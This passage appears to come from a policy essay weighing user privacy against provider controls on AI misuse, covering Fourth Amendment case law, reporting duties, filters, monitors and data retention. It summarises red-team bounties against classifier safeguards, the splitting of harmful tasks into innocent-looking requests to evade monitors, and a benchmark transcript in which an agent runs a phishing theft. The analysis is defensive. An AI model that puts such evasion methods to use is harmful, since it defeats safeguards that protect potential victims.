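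These cases show the danger of a large archive, but the archives were not created by a duty to prevent misuse. Companies store conversations for their own reasons, and Christakis points out that the memory and personalisation that make chatbots useful also make the records easy to search and disclose. A Washington Post review, carried by the Daily Herald, found a dozen court cases citing chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the police or an opposing party had found the transcript on the user's own device rather than getting it from the provider. An objection to a new legal duty should count only the records and disclosures that the duty would add. It might add little at a company that already keeps everything, but it would add a great deal at one that would otherwise delete conversations after a day.

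Civil-liberties groups worry most about government access to chatbot records. Malkin (2026) reports in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* that the US Justice Department has already cited the ChatGPT history of the man charged with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The police had a suspect in that case, but EFF is more troubled by "reverse" warrants, in which the police have no suspect and ask a company to search everyone's data for one. Police use geofence warrants to find out who was near a given place, and keyword warrants to find out who searched for a given phrase online. Christakis expects reverse-prompt warrants, which police would use to find out who had typed a given request to a chatbot.

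Government demands for user data can multiply quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). EFF wants chatbot companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, to warn users before complying with a demand so that they can contest it, and to regularly publish the number of demands they receive. These promises would limit what the state gets from an archive of chats, but the company could still read the archive.

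### When the police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search. Whether police need a warrant to get a chatbot conversation from the provider depends first on whether getting it counts as a search.

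Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Two decisions in the 1970s removed this protection from many records that businesses hold. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the numbers that a telephone subscriber dials. Applied literally, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave chatbot users with no protection, since they give everything they type to a company.

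Courts have since narrowed the doctrine for digital records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the police need a warrant to make an internet provider hand over the contents of a customer's emails. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless company was a search. It declined to follow *Miller* and *Smith*, reasoning that location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers do, and that people do not really "share" them, because modern life requires a phone and the phone creates the records.

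*Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, went further. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant to obtain location records from Google. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search. It rejected the government's argument that it was not one because the records covered only about two hours and the suspect had chosen to turn on the feature that created them. Five of the six justices reasoned that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". They compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

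A chatbot conversation resembles an email or a private document more than a deposit slip, so the comparison favours chatbot users. But the Court did not need the comparison to decide the case, and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil-liberties group, calls the passage a hopeful signal that "isn't the law yet". Lower courts could still rule differently. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as the lawyer William Fallon points out. EFF therefore goes too far in saying that settled constitutional law already requires a warrant for chatbot conversations, though its claim is a good prediction. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) expects courts to protect material more readily the more a user treats it as his own and the more it reveals about him, and many chats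 meet both criteria.

A warrant requirement would still leave gaps. The Supreme Court sent *Chatrie* back to a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, so it is still unclear whether the police could lawfully get a warrant covering everyone who typed a certain prompt. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the ruling may affect warrants for search terms but does not predict how. Records that identify a user have less protection than the words the user types. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the police could obtain a Facebook user's basic subscriber details and login addresses without a warrant. A law that made AI companies verify their users would therefore add to the records easiest for the police to get.

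The largest gap is that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. The police may need a warrant to demand a user's chatbot conversation, but a company that finds it on its own initiative can hand it over without one. Federal statutes limit such disclosures, with exceptions that include the user's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the main statute, written for email and similar services, applies to chatbot companies directly.

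### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Constitution does not restrict private searches, so it matters a great deal when a company's search stops being private. Most of the answers come from the law on child sexual abuse material. Under *Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and up to $1 million for a repeat offence. But the statute explicitly does not require a provider to monitor its users or search for the material.

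Appeals courts have relied on that clause to uphold the system, as the Ninth Circuit did in *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022). A money-transfer company had told Yahoo about ten users who were selling child-abuse material from the Philippines. Yahoo traced connected accounts, found messages in which Carsten Rosenow arranged to abuse children there, and reported him. Rosenow argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his messages as government agents and therefore needed a warrant.

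Rosenow relied on *Skinner* (1989), in which the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches. Federal rules required some of the tests and only permitted others. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches because the rules overrode conflicting contracts, stopped employees from refusing and showed that the government wanted the results. The Ninth Circuit distinguished Rosenow's case because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", and Yahoo and Facebook were free not to search. They also had business reasons to search, since advertisers and customers avoid a service known for child abuse. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, if the companies had only wanted to help the police, that would have weighed toward treating their searches as government searches.

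One judge dissented over Yahoo, finding that its motive for searching was tied to the government's enforcement of the criminal law. The facts about Facebook show how little can separate a private search from a government one. An FBI agent sent Facebook a subpoena for basic account details and marked the case as one of child safety. She did not know that this label would trigger an automatic review of Rosenow's messages. Facebook reported what the review found, and the agent acknowledged that she would otherwise have needed a warrant to get this information. The court found no government search, because Facebook was following its own policy.

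If Congress required AI companies to search every conversation for signs of crime, courts would probably treat the searches as the government's own. The searches could still be lawful, since the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests of railway workers as government searches but upheld them as reasonable. But defendants could challenge the evidence, and a judge who found the scanning unreasonable could exclude it. A monitoring law could therefore make some criminals harder to convict than they are under voluntary monitoring.

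Tort liability falls somewhere between the two. A court that held a provider negligent for failing to monitor would make it expensive not to search, though it would not be ordering a search. A statute that offered immunity to companies that monitor would put similar pressure on them. Rosenow's case does not settle whether such pressure would be enough government encouragement for the Fourth Amendment to apply. A legislature would be safer requiring a control that reports nothing, such as a filter that blocks nudified images, because it gives the police no evidence to use against anyone.

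### Europe's rule against general monitoring

European law draws a similar line by statute. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, forbids governments to place intermediaries under a general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule when it refused to let a Belgian music-rights society force a social network to filter all its users' files for pirated music, at the network's own expense and with no time limit. The rule allows narrower orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the same court held that a national court could make Facebook remove posts identical to one already ruled defamatory, and closely equivalent posts if Facebook did not have to assess each one afresh.

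How this applies to AI is less clear. The Act protects intermediaries, such as services that host users' content, whereas a model generates its own answers. A chatbot company might therefore be unable to rely on Article 8 for its chatbot's outputs, although storing what users type looks more like hosting. The Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. It requires any law that limits privacy to be necessary and proportionate, and Abelson and colleagues hold that it rules out bulk surveillance without a warrant or suspicion. A duty to block one defined kind of image is much more likely to pass that test than a duty to look for crime in general.

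### A narrower duty to monitor

In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, De Mello Barreto (2025) accepts much of the surveillance objection and tries to design a reporting duty that withstands it. He limits the duty to catastrophic misuse, mainly help with biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He argues that internal monitoring is not enough in these cases because a user banned by one company can move to another, so companies need a central place to report what they find.

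His other model, alongside the child-abuse statute, is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required American banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped it survive: the government could not see the records without legal process, the rules covered specific categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

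He recognises that conversations reveal more than bank records do, so he suggests extra safeguards for AI:

- Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Companies could not send conversations in bulk unless the system had flagged them.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period, unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could not use it for any other purpose, even if it revealed a lesser crime.
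- Independent boards would watch for expansion, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

This would be much better than open-ended monitoring, but it covers neither test case. Phishing and nudification are serious but not the kind of catastrophe he has in mind, and adding them would bring back the broad monitoring he wants to avoid. His proposal therefore shows at most that some duty to monitor can be justified. Software would also still examine every conversation to find the few that match. Abelson and colleagues would object to that, since they favour scanning only where a court has authorised it.

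In 2025, he thought the weakest point in the case for protecting chats under *Carpenter* was that people choose to type them, whereas a phone records its location automatically. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court has since protected records from a feature that users had to switch on. This makes his conclusion, that blanket monitoring might be constitutionally suspect, more likely to be right.

Both of his models also partly support the prediction that duties expand. Two years after *Shultz*, the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that customers had no constitutional privacy in records that the Bank Secrecy Act required their bank to keep, though Congress restored some protection by statute in 1978. Congress later extended the Act to require reports of many kinds of suspicious transactions. In 2024 it added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to what providers must report under section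 2258A, raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and lengthened the time for which providers must preserve reported content from 90 days to a year. Congress has kept the clause against compulsory monitoring, and in 2018 spelled it out more fully, so that it now covers searching, screening and scanning. This history suggests that a list of reportable crimes will probably grow, but that an explicit ban on compulsory searching can last.

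De Mello Barreto acknowledges a drawback of that ban. If a company must report only what it finds, it may prefer not to look. He gives the example of Meta, which reports child-abuse material on public Facebook pages but cannot detect it in WhatsApp messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them by default. Companies often look even without a legal duty to do so. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020, according to Abelson and colleagues. Fear for its brand, like Yahoo's, would give an AI company a similar reason to look for terrorists. But a company that thinks a search will mostly produce lawsuits and bad publicity may decide not to look, and a fine for failing to report what it knows gives it no reason to learn more. Compulsory record-keeping would make it harder for companies to stay ignorant, but it would also create the archive that critics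 fear.

AI companies can also choose a design that prevents them from seeing users' conversations. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware the company cannot see into. Christakis observes that the police, litigants and hackers can't easily get a conversation that the provider cannot read, and that the provider can't step in to prevent harm either. The second point is too broad, because the model inside the hardware still processes each request and can refuse it as trained. A stateless filter could also run beside the model and block the colleague's picture without telling Meta who had asked for it. But to link forty phishing emails to one account, or to warn the police about a threat, Meta would have to give up the design or add a scanner that reports what it finds, and such a scanner would reopen the dispute over Apple's plan.

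## Can a control recognise misuse without knowing the user?

The surveillance objection depends on the factual claim that a provider can't stop misuse without learning about the person responsible. Tests of filters and monitors show that this is true of some kinds of misuse but not others.

### A request without its context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is dangerous depends mostly on how someone uses it, which is information the model doesn't have. A phishing email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the sender has no reason to show it to the model. They conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

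They find the same problem in other cases. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model could be certain of never helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information. A model also can't tell whether an essay question is a student's homework.

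Nobody in these examples has to trick the model, so making it harder to trick would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream, where attackers use what the model wrote. Against phishing, these are email scanners, which Anderljung and Hazell also favour, and lists of malicious web addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences place a heavy burden on everyone else. For example, the whole public has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. They think developers morally ought to bear some of that burden, but see no legal tool for making them do so.

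The argument is convincing for phishing, but it doesn't cover all misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions for child sexual abuse imagery and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, since these are a problem whatever the user does with them. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. That seems right, so someone has to decide which kinds of misuse to handle in the model and which in the system around it.

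The essay supports opponents of surveillance less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to review an account afterwards than to judge a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests, and analysts can compare them with an attack that has already happened. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. So for misuse like phishing, they accept that the provider needs to know more about the user, and they favour letting it get that information.

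### Three kinds of misuse

Depending on the kind of misuse, the evidence of harm may be in the output itself, in the subject of the request, or only in the user's purpose.

| Where the evidence lies | Examples | Control that suits it | Who bears the cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the output | Child sexual abuse imagery, nudification | A filter on uploads and outputs that keeps no record | People making lawful nude images |
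| In the subject | Work on chemical or biological weapons | A filter on the subject, with access for verified specialists | Scientists in nearby fields |
| In the purpose | Persuasive emails, security testing | Downstream defences, and monitoring of conversations or accounts | Potentially everyone |

Child sexual abuse imagery is the easiest case because no explanation from the user would make it acceptable. Nudification is slightly harder. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception to their argument, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't know whether the person depicted consented. A model can avoid producing such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that restriction worthwhile, and many developers already impose it, but they think refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

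The filter for the colleague's photograph can therefore refuse every request to undress a real person in an uploaded picture, without establishing consent. This includes the rare request from someone who has agreed to it. That person loses a little, and the provider learns nothing about anyone. To allow consensual requests, a provider would need proof of who was in the picture and what they had agreed to, so the stricter rule is also more private in this case.

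If a request is about weapons, that is evidence of harm but not proof. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask similar questions, though far fewer honest people ask how to purify a restricted chemical than how to word an email. The provider can refuse everyone's requests on the most dangerous subjects with only a modest total loss to honest users, but that loss falls almost entirely on a small group of scientists.

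Security testing shows why requests have to be sorted more finely than by field. In its training data for a hacking filter, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Reflection AI, treats writing software patches as always harmless and releasing a self-spreading program as always harmful. It treats scanning a network and testing its defences as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. So a provider can block some hacking requests on sight, but the largest grey area is work that security staff do every day.

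Providers can sometimes shrink the grey area without asking who the user is. Irregular points out that a program which encrypts large parts of a file system in a non-standard way is more likely to be ransomware than a privacy tool. It also suggests refusing to write attacks on newly published flaws, while allowing attacks on older flaws that most systems should have fixed. Both rules will still stop some honest testers, who may have the most reason to check a new flaw quickly.

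No such rule is available for the bank email, because the thief can leave out whatever a filter looks for and add it later by hand.

### How banknote detection works

The banknote check in colour copiers and Photoshop is the best existing example of a control that blocks misuse of a general-purpose tool without reporting anyone. Copiers look for a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their notes. Murdoch (2006) explains in *Software detection of banknote images* that image editors such as Photoshop, home printers and scanners later adopted a separate system whose workings are not public. Experiments suggest that this system looks for a digital watermark, a faint signal embedded in the note's design.

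The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group commissioned the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, Photoshop will not open a detailed image of a banknote. It doesn't check whether the user is a forger or an advertiser. The group's own explanation, *CDS*, states that the system does not track how people use their computers and that independent tests found no effect on privacy.

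A control that refuses everyone also blocks lawful uses. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), an email from the US Federal Reserve to other officials, passed on an Adobe manager's draft reply to angry customers. The manager conceded that Photoshop would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes. Anyone who needed a picture of a $20 bill for a brochure could ask the Bureau of Engraving and Printing for an approved image that Photoshop would open. Adobe could refuse everyone because honest users had this alternative.

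Customers also feared that the list of forbidden images would grow. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reported complaints that copyrighted or adult pictures might be blocked next. Adobe's help page still describes only a check on banknotes, which suggests that a narrow control can stay narrow for two decades. But outsiders can do little to verify this. Murdoch's slides, *Software Detection of Currency*, note that even the companies whose programs contained the detector did not know how it worked. An AI provider could do better by publishing what its filter blocks and letting auditors test it.

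Colour copiers are a less reassuring precedent than Photoshop, because many of them also make their users traceable. In the mid-1980s, Xerox and Canon developed a system that prints tiny yellow dots on every page, encoding the machine's serial number and the time of printing. The public learned of it in 2004, when Dutch authorities used the dots to look for counterfeiters. The banknote check affects only pictures of money, but the dots appear on everything printed, including a whistleblower's letter. Both address counterfeiting, and a company can adopt the check without the dots.

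A nudification filter, like the banknote check, can work without knowing who the user is, but it will be less accurate because a photograph of a colleague has no built-in mark to detect. The filter has to judge from the picture whether it shows a real person and whether the edit would undress her, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### What filters on a subject can achieve

The best published evidence on filters concerns weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. Permitted subjects include school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many example requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers trained one filter on the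 requests and another on the answers. The answer filter scores text as the guarded model produces it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more lenient one. In automated tests with attacks not used in training, the model with the new filters refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. The new filters raised the share of real user requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased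 the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous version needed. Every exchange is first checked by a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while answering. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. The researchers ran the system on live traffic during December 2025 without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

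The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the improvement in refusals look larger than it was, because Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of live requests. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer than the final one. The clearest gain is in cost, which makes it harder for a small company to claim that filtering is unaffordable.

The new system also resisted attack well. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is too few to estimate a failure rate with confidence. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme broke one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and substantial effort. People can evade filters, but this often makes the model less useful to them. On a test of difficult science questions, one evasion method cut a model's accuracy from 74%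 to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

These filters can be stateless, because they need only what the user and the model wrote. For weapons, this is good evidence against the claim that effective controls require surveillance. But the 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic. Most people never ask Claude about toxic chemicals, so the rate could be far higher for chemists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged innocent scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

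### When the conversation reveals the purpose

Filters of this kind do worse when harm depends on the user's purpose, but they can still detect some misuse because users often reveal their purpose as they go along. The hacking filter from Alfano and colleagues is also a probe, and it keeps a running memory across messages. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, carried out tasks. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult innocent conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. It slowed the agent's model by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor.

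*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measures how much the rest of the conversation helps a monitor detect misuse. It assembles about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tests 17 arrangements of monitors on them. In one part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests that look innocent on their own. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of these cases, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Each was allowed to flag up to 10% of the innocent transcripts.

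For this improvement, the monitor had to keep a record of one conversation, but it did not need the user's name, account or earlier chats. A provider could run such a monitor during the conversation and delete its notes when the conversation ends. If the user spreads the requests over several conversations, only account-level monitoring will help.

The benchmark also shows how agents change Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, receives the victims' passwords, logs in with them and forwards the stolen data. The draft alone might have been ambiguous, but the later steps are not. In 2024 it was natural to imagine a model that only wrote the text. A model that also sends the email and handles the replies has much of the context that they said it lacked. A careful thief will still ask for the text alone and send it himself, so the model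 will still lack that context, but he gives up the automation that makes an agent attractive.

Detecting misuse is easier than raising the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The alarm fell in that window in only 17% of the split-up tasks for the monitor that read everything, and in about 50% for the best arrangement. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, during preparation that had not yet harmed anyone. An early alarm may suit a provider that wants to stop an attack, but it also means the monitor is flagging conversations that could still turn out to be innocent.

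Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent declined the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed. The police might disagree, since someone who asks for help with a crime reveals an intention even if the agent refuses. But the provider has already prevented whatever harm its own model could do, so flagging the transcript matters only if the provider wants to act against the person.

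One large caveat to these results is that a single language model wrote nearly all of the agents' actions. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good scores don't show that a monitor would catch a determined adversary. They describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and caution against treating their scores as proof that monitors are ready to control real traffic. A company that stopped 10% of innocent conversations would soon lose most of its customers.

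### Verifying the user instead of guessing

If the content of a request can't establish its purpose, the provider can ask for better evidence about the user. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) starts from the problem that users can lie to any filter that infers purpose from the conversation. A confirmation from a university's virology department is much harder to fake than a user's own claim to be a virologist.

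Wybitul proposes to tie such credentials to the model's specialist knowledge. Training would update a small part of the model, called an expert module, only on examples from a sensitive field such as advanced virology. The specialist knowledge would collect in that module, and the model would learn to activate it when needed. If a user then asked which features of a virus human antibodies recognise, the model would begin to answer and activate the virology module, which would trigger a check of the user's credentials. If the user had none, the answer would stop and the user would see an explanation of what verification is required.

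Because the detector would be part of the model, it could not fall behind the model in ability, as a smaller and cheaper monitor can. Most users would never need to verify anything, but for advanced biology, chemical synthesis and advanced hacking, an outside company would check the user's work email address and ask the institution to confirm the user's affiliation.

Wybitul has not built the proposed system, and researchers have tried the underlying training method only on smaller models. The paper leaves open which subjects should count as sensitive, which credentials should unlock them and how often the module would switch on by mistake. Checking users before giving them access to powerful tools is a much older practice, and in 2024 Irregular already called it widely adopted. Linking a credential to a particular part of the model is still untested.

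Even if it worked, a credential would show where someone works but not what they intend. It would admit a hostile laboratory employee and exclude an honest researcher who has no institution. The plan also reduces surveillance less than it might seem to, because Wybitul would log verified users' activity for audits and keep extra records of borderline answers for later review. Still, only specialists would have to identify themselves, so the plan would intrude on far fewer people than identifying everyone. It suits weapons research and more advanced security testing but, like other identity checks, does little about the bank email.

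### Rare misuse and false alarms

In the earlier example, most of the filter's alarms were false because misuse was rare. The same is true of a far more accurate filter. Suppose a provider has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse. Its filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent conversations.

True flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False flags: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

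Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

The filter wrongly flags about 105 conversations for every one it rightly flags. This ratio depends much more on the false-positive rate and how common misuse is than on the share of misuse caught. The table shows how the ratio changes when one or two of the invented figures are changed at a time.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Share that are right |
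|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| The filter flags 0.05% of innocent conversations | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| The filter flags 10% of innocent conversations and catches 96% of misuse | 960 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Misuse is 100 times as common | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
| A second, fully independent filter of equal accuracy must agree | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The 10% row uses the misuse-monitoring benchmark's limit on false positives and its best result for a monitor that reads the whole conversation. The last row is too optimistic, because two filters tend to make the same mistakes. If one filter mistakes a novelist's poisoning scene for a murder plan, the other probably will too. Combining different types of filter helps somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the judgements of their probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers.

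Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for AI behaviour that may harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Whether such behaviour hurts someone depends on that person's circumstances, so the team assessed the AI's responses instead of diagnosing the user. Their best detector found 76% of the behaviour, and 86% of its flags were right. But they deliberately chose test responses with many examples of the behaviour, so a smaller share of the flags would be right in ordinary conversations, where it is rarer.

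How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose the filter only refuses the request. With the values from the earlier worked example, in which an innocent request is worth $2 and a misuse does $5,000 of harm, the 100,000 wrong refusals cost $200,000 and the 950 right ones prevent $4.75 million of harm. This ignores displacement, which would reduce both figures. At 105 false flags for each true one, refusing is worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal costs less than about $48. Most cost far less, since the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and nobody else learns that the request was flagged.

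Now suppose that the provider sends every flagged conversation to the police, and that a wrongful report costs an innocent person $1,000 in legal fees, lost work and distress (also an invented figure). The 100,000 false reports would then do $100 million of harm. Preventing all 950 misuses would save only $4.75 million, and the police would be unlikely to prevent them all, because they would first have to find the 950 real cases among more than 100,000 files.

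False reports are easier to justify for the gravest crimes. If each true report prevented a killing, many people would accept 105 false ones, at least if the police treated the people reported gently. But weighing harms and benefits leaves out the unfairness to the person reported. An innocent user whose request is refused loses an answer, whereas one whose conversation goes to the police has strangers reading private words and may have to explain them to an officer. Companies therefore normally have staff review a flagged conversation before they report anyone, although the review is itself an intrusion. A filter that only refuses requests needs neither this review nor the user's identity, because a wrong refusal does so little harm.

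## How much monitoring do controls need?

A provider can refuse a request to undress a colleague in a photograph without storing the request. To catch a thief who writes forty fraudulent bank emails, it has to keep a record of earlier requests. The table compares the main controls by the information they need.

| Control | What the provider or its software reads | How long it must keep it | Tied to a person? | Misuse missed without it |
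|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The current conversation | Only while the model answers | No | Openly harmful requests |
| Stateless filter | One request or output | Only during the check | No | Harmful requests that get past the model's training |
| Account-level monitoring | Many conversations, or summaries of them | Weeks, commonly 30 days | To an account, though not always to a name | Campaigns spread over many requests |
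| Identity check | A phone number, work address or identity document | As long as the user has access | Yes | Banned users who return, and outsiders seeking expert capabilities |
| Human review | Conversations that software has flagged | Until the case is over, sometimes years | Usually | Cases that software misjudges |

The third column shows the data each control needs, but the product often stores more. ChatGPT and Claude save conversations so that users can return to them, and a refused request can stay in the user's history for years.

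Some controls create a need for others. Account bans lead to identity checks, since banned users can return under new names. Even with identity checks, an approved user can do anything if there is no monitoring, and so can a thief with that user's password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

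### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

When a ChatGPT user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for Claude's consumer plans. But if Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Anthropic normally deletes incognito chats on Claude's business plans within 30 days, but it makes an exception for flagged ones too.

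The long retention periods may mostly affect innocent people. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a company that kept every flagged chat for two years would hold about 105 innocent conversations for each one that involved misuse. A company can keep fewer innocent chats by requiring stronger evidence to keep a chat than to refuse a request, or by deleting a chat once a reviewer has dismissed the flag.

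Developers who build a model into their own software connect to it through an application programming interface (API), which has separate rules. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect itself or others from harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks. On its own API, Anthropic keeps no conversation text by default for most models, according to its *API and data retention*, though it may keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

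Approved business customers can get zero data retention from OpenAI, which then stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request. Even for these customers, software scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review regardless of the customer's contract. A service can therefore filter uploads and keep only the images it flags. A filter against nudification could keep even less, because it could block the edit and discard the picture.

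OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Under one version, called Safety Retention, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

OpenAI also estimates the age of ChatGPT's consumer users. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction in ChatGPT to Apply Teen Safeguards*, the software bases its estimate on the account's age, the hours when the person is active, patterns of use over time and any age the user has stated. Users who seem to be under 18 see less material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI says in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities* that users whose age is uncertain get the under-18 version and that adults can verify their age.

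Age estimation spares most adults from showing identity documents, but only because software analyses everyone's behaviour. Checking everyone's documents instead would reveal nothing about their habits, but it would give the company a file of names that hackers would want to steal and that police can obtain more easily than conversations.

### Where stored conversations end up

The lawsuit between the *New York Times* and OpenAI shows that a court can override a deletion policy. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence in its copyright case, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI appealed to the district judge. The magistrate judge clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI told API customers with zero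 data retention that the order did not affect them because it had never stored their data.

A preservation order only stops a company from destroying records. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but in December the court ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations mentioned earlier. Removing account details from the conversations only partly protects users, because people type their own names, employers and illnesses into a chat.

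The newspaper's demand covered ChatGPT's saved history and API content that OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days. OpenAI keeps its API logs for that period largely to catch abuse, so records made to prevent misuse probably did come within reach of someone who wanted them for another purpose. A short retention period limits the damage, because a court order can cover only the last few weeks of records and whatever arrives afterwards, but OpenAI could have kept the text entirely out of reach only by never storing it.

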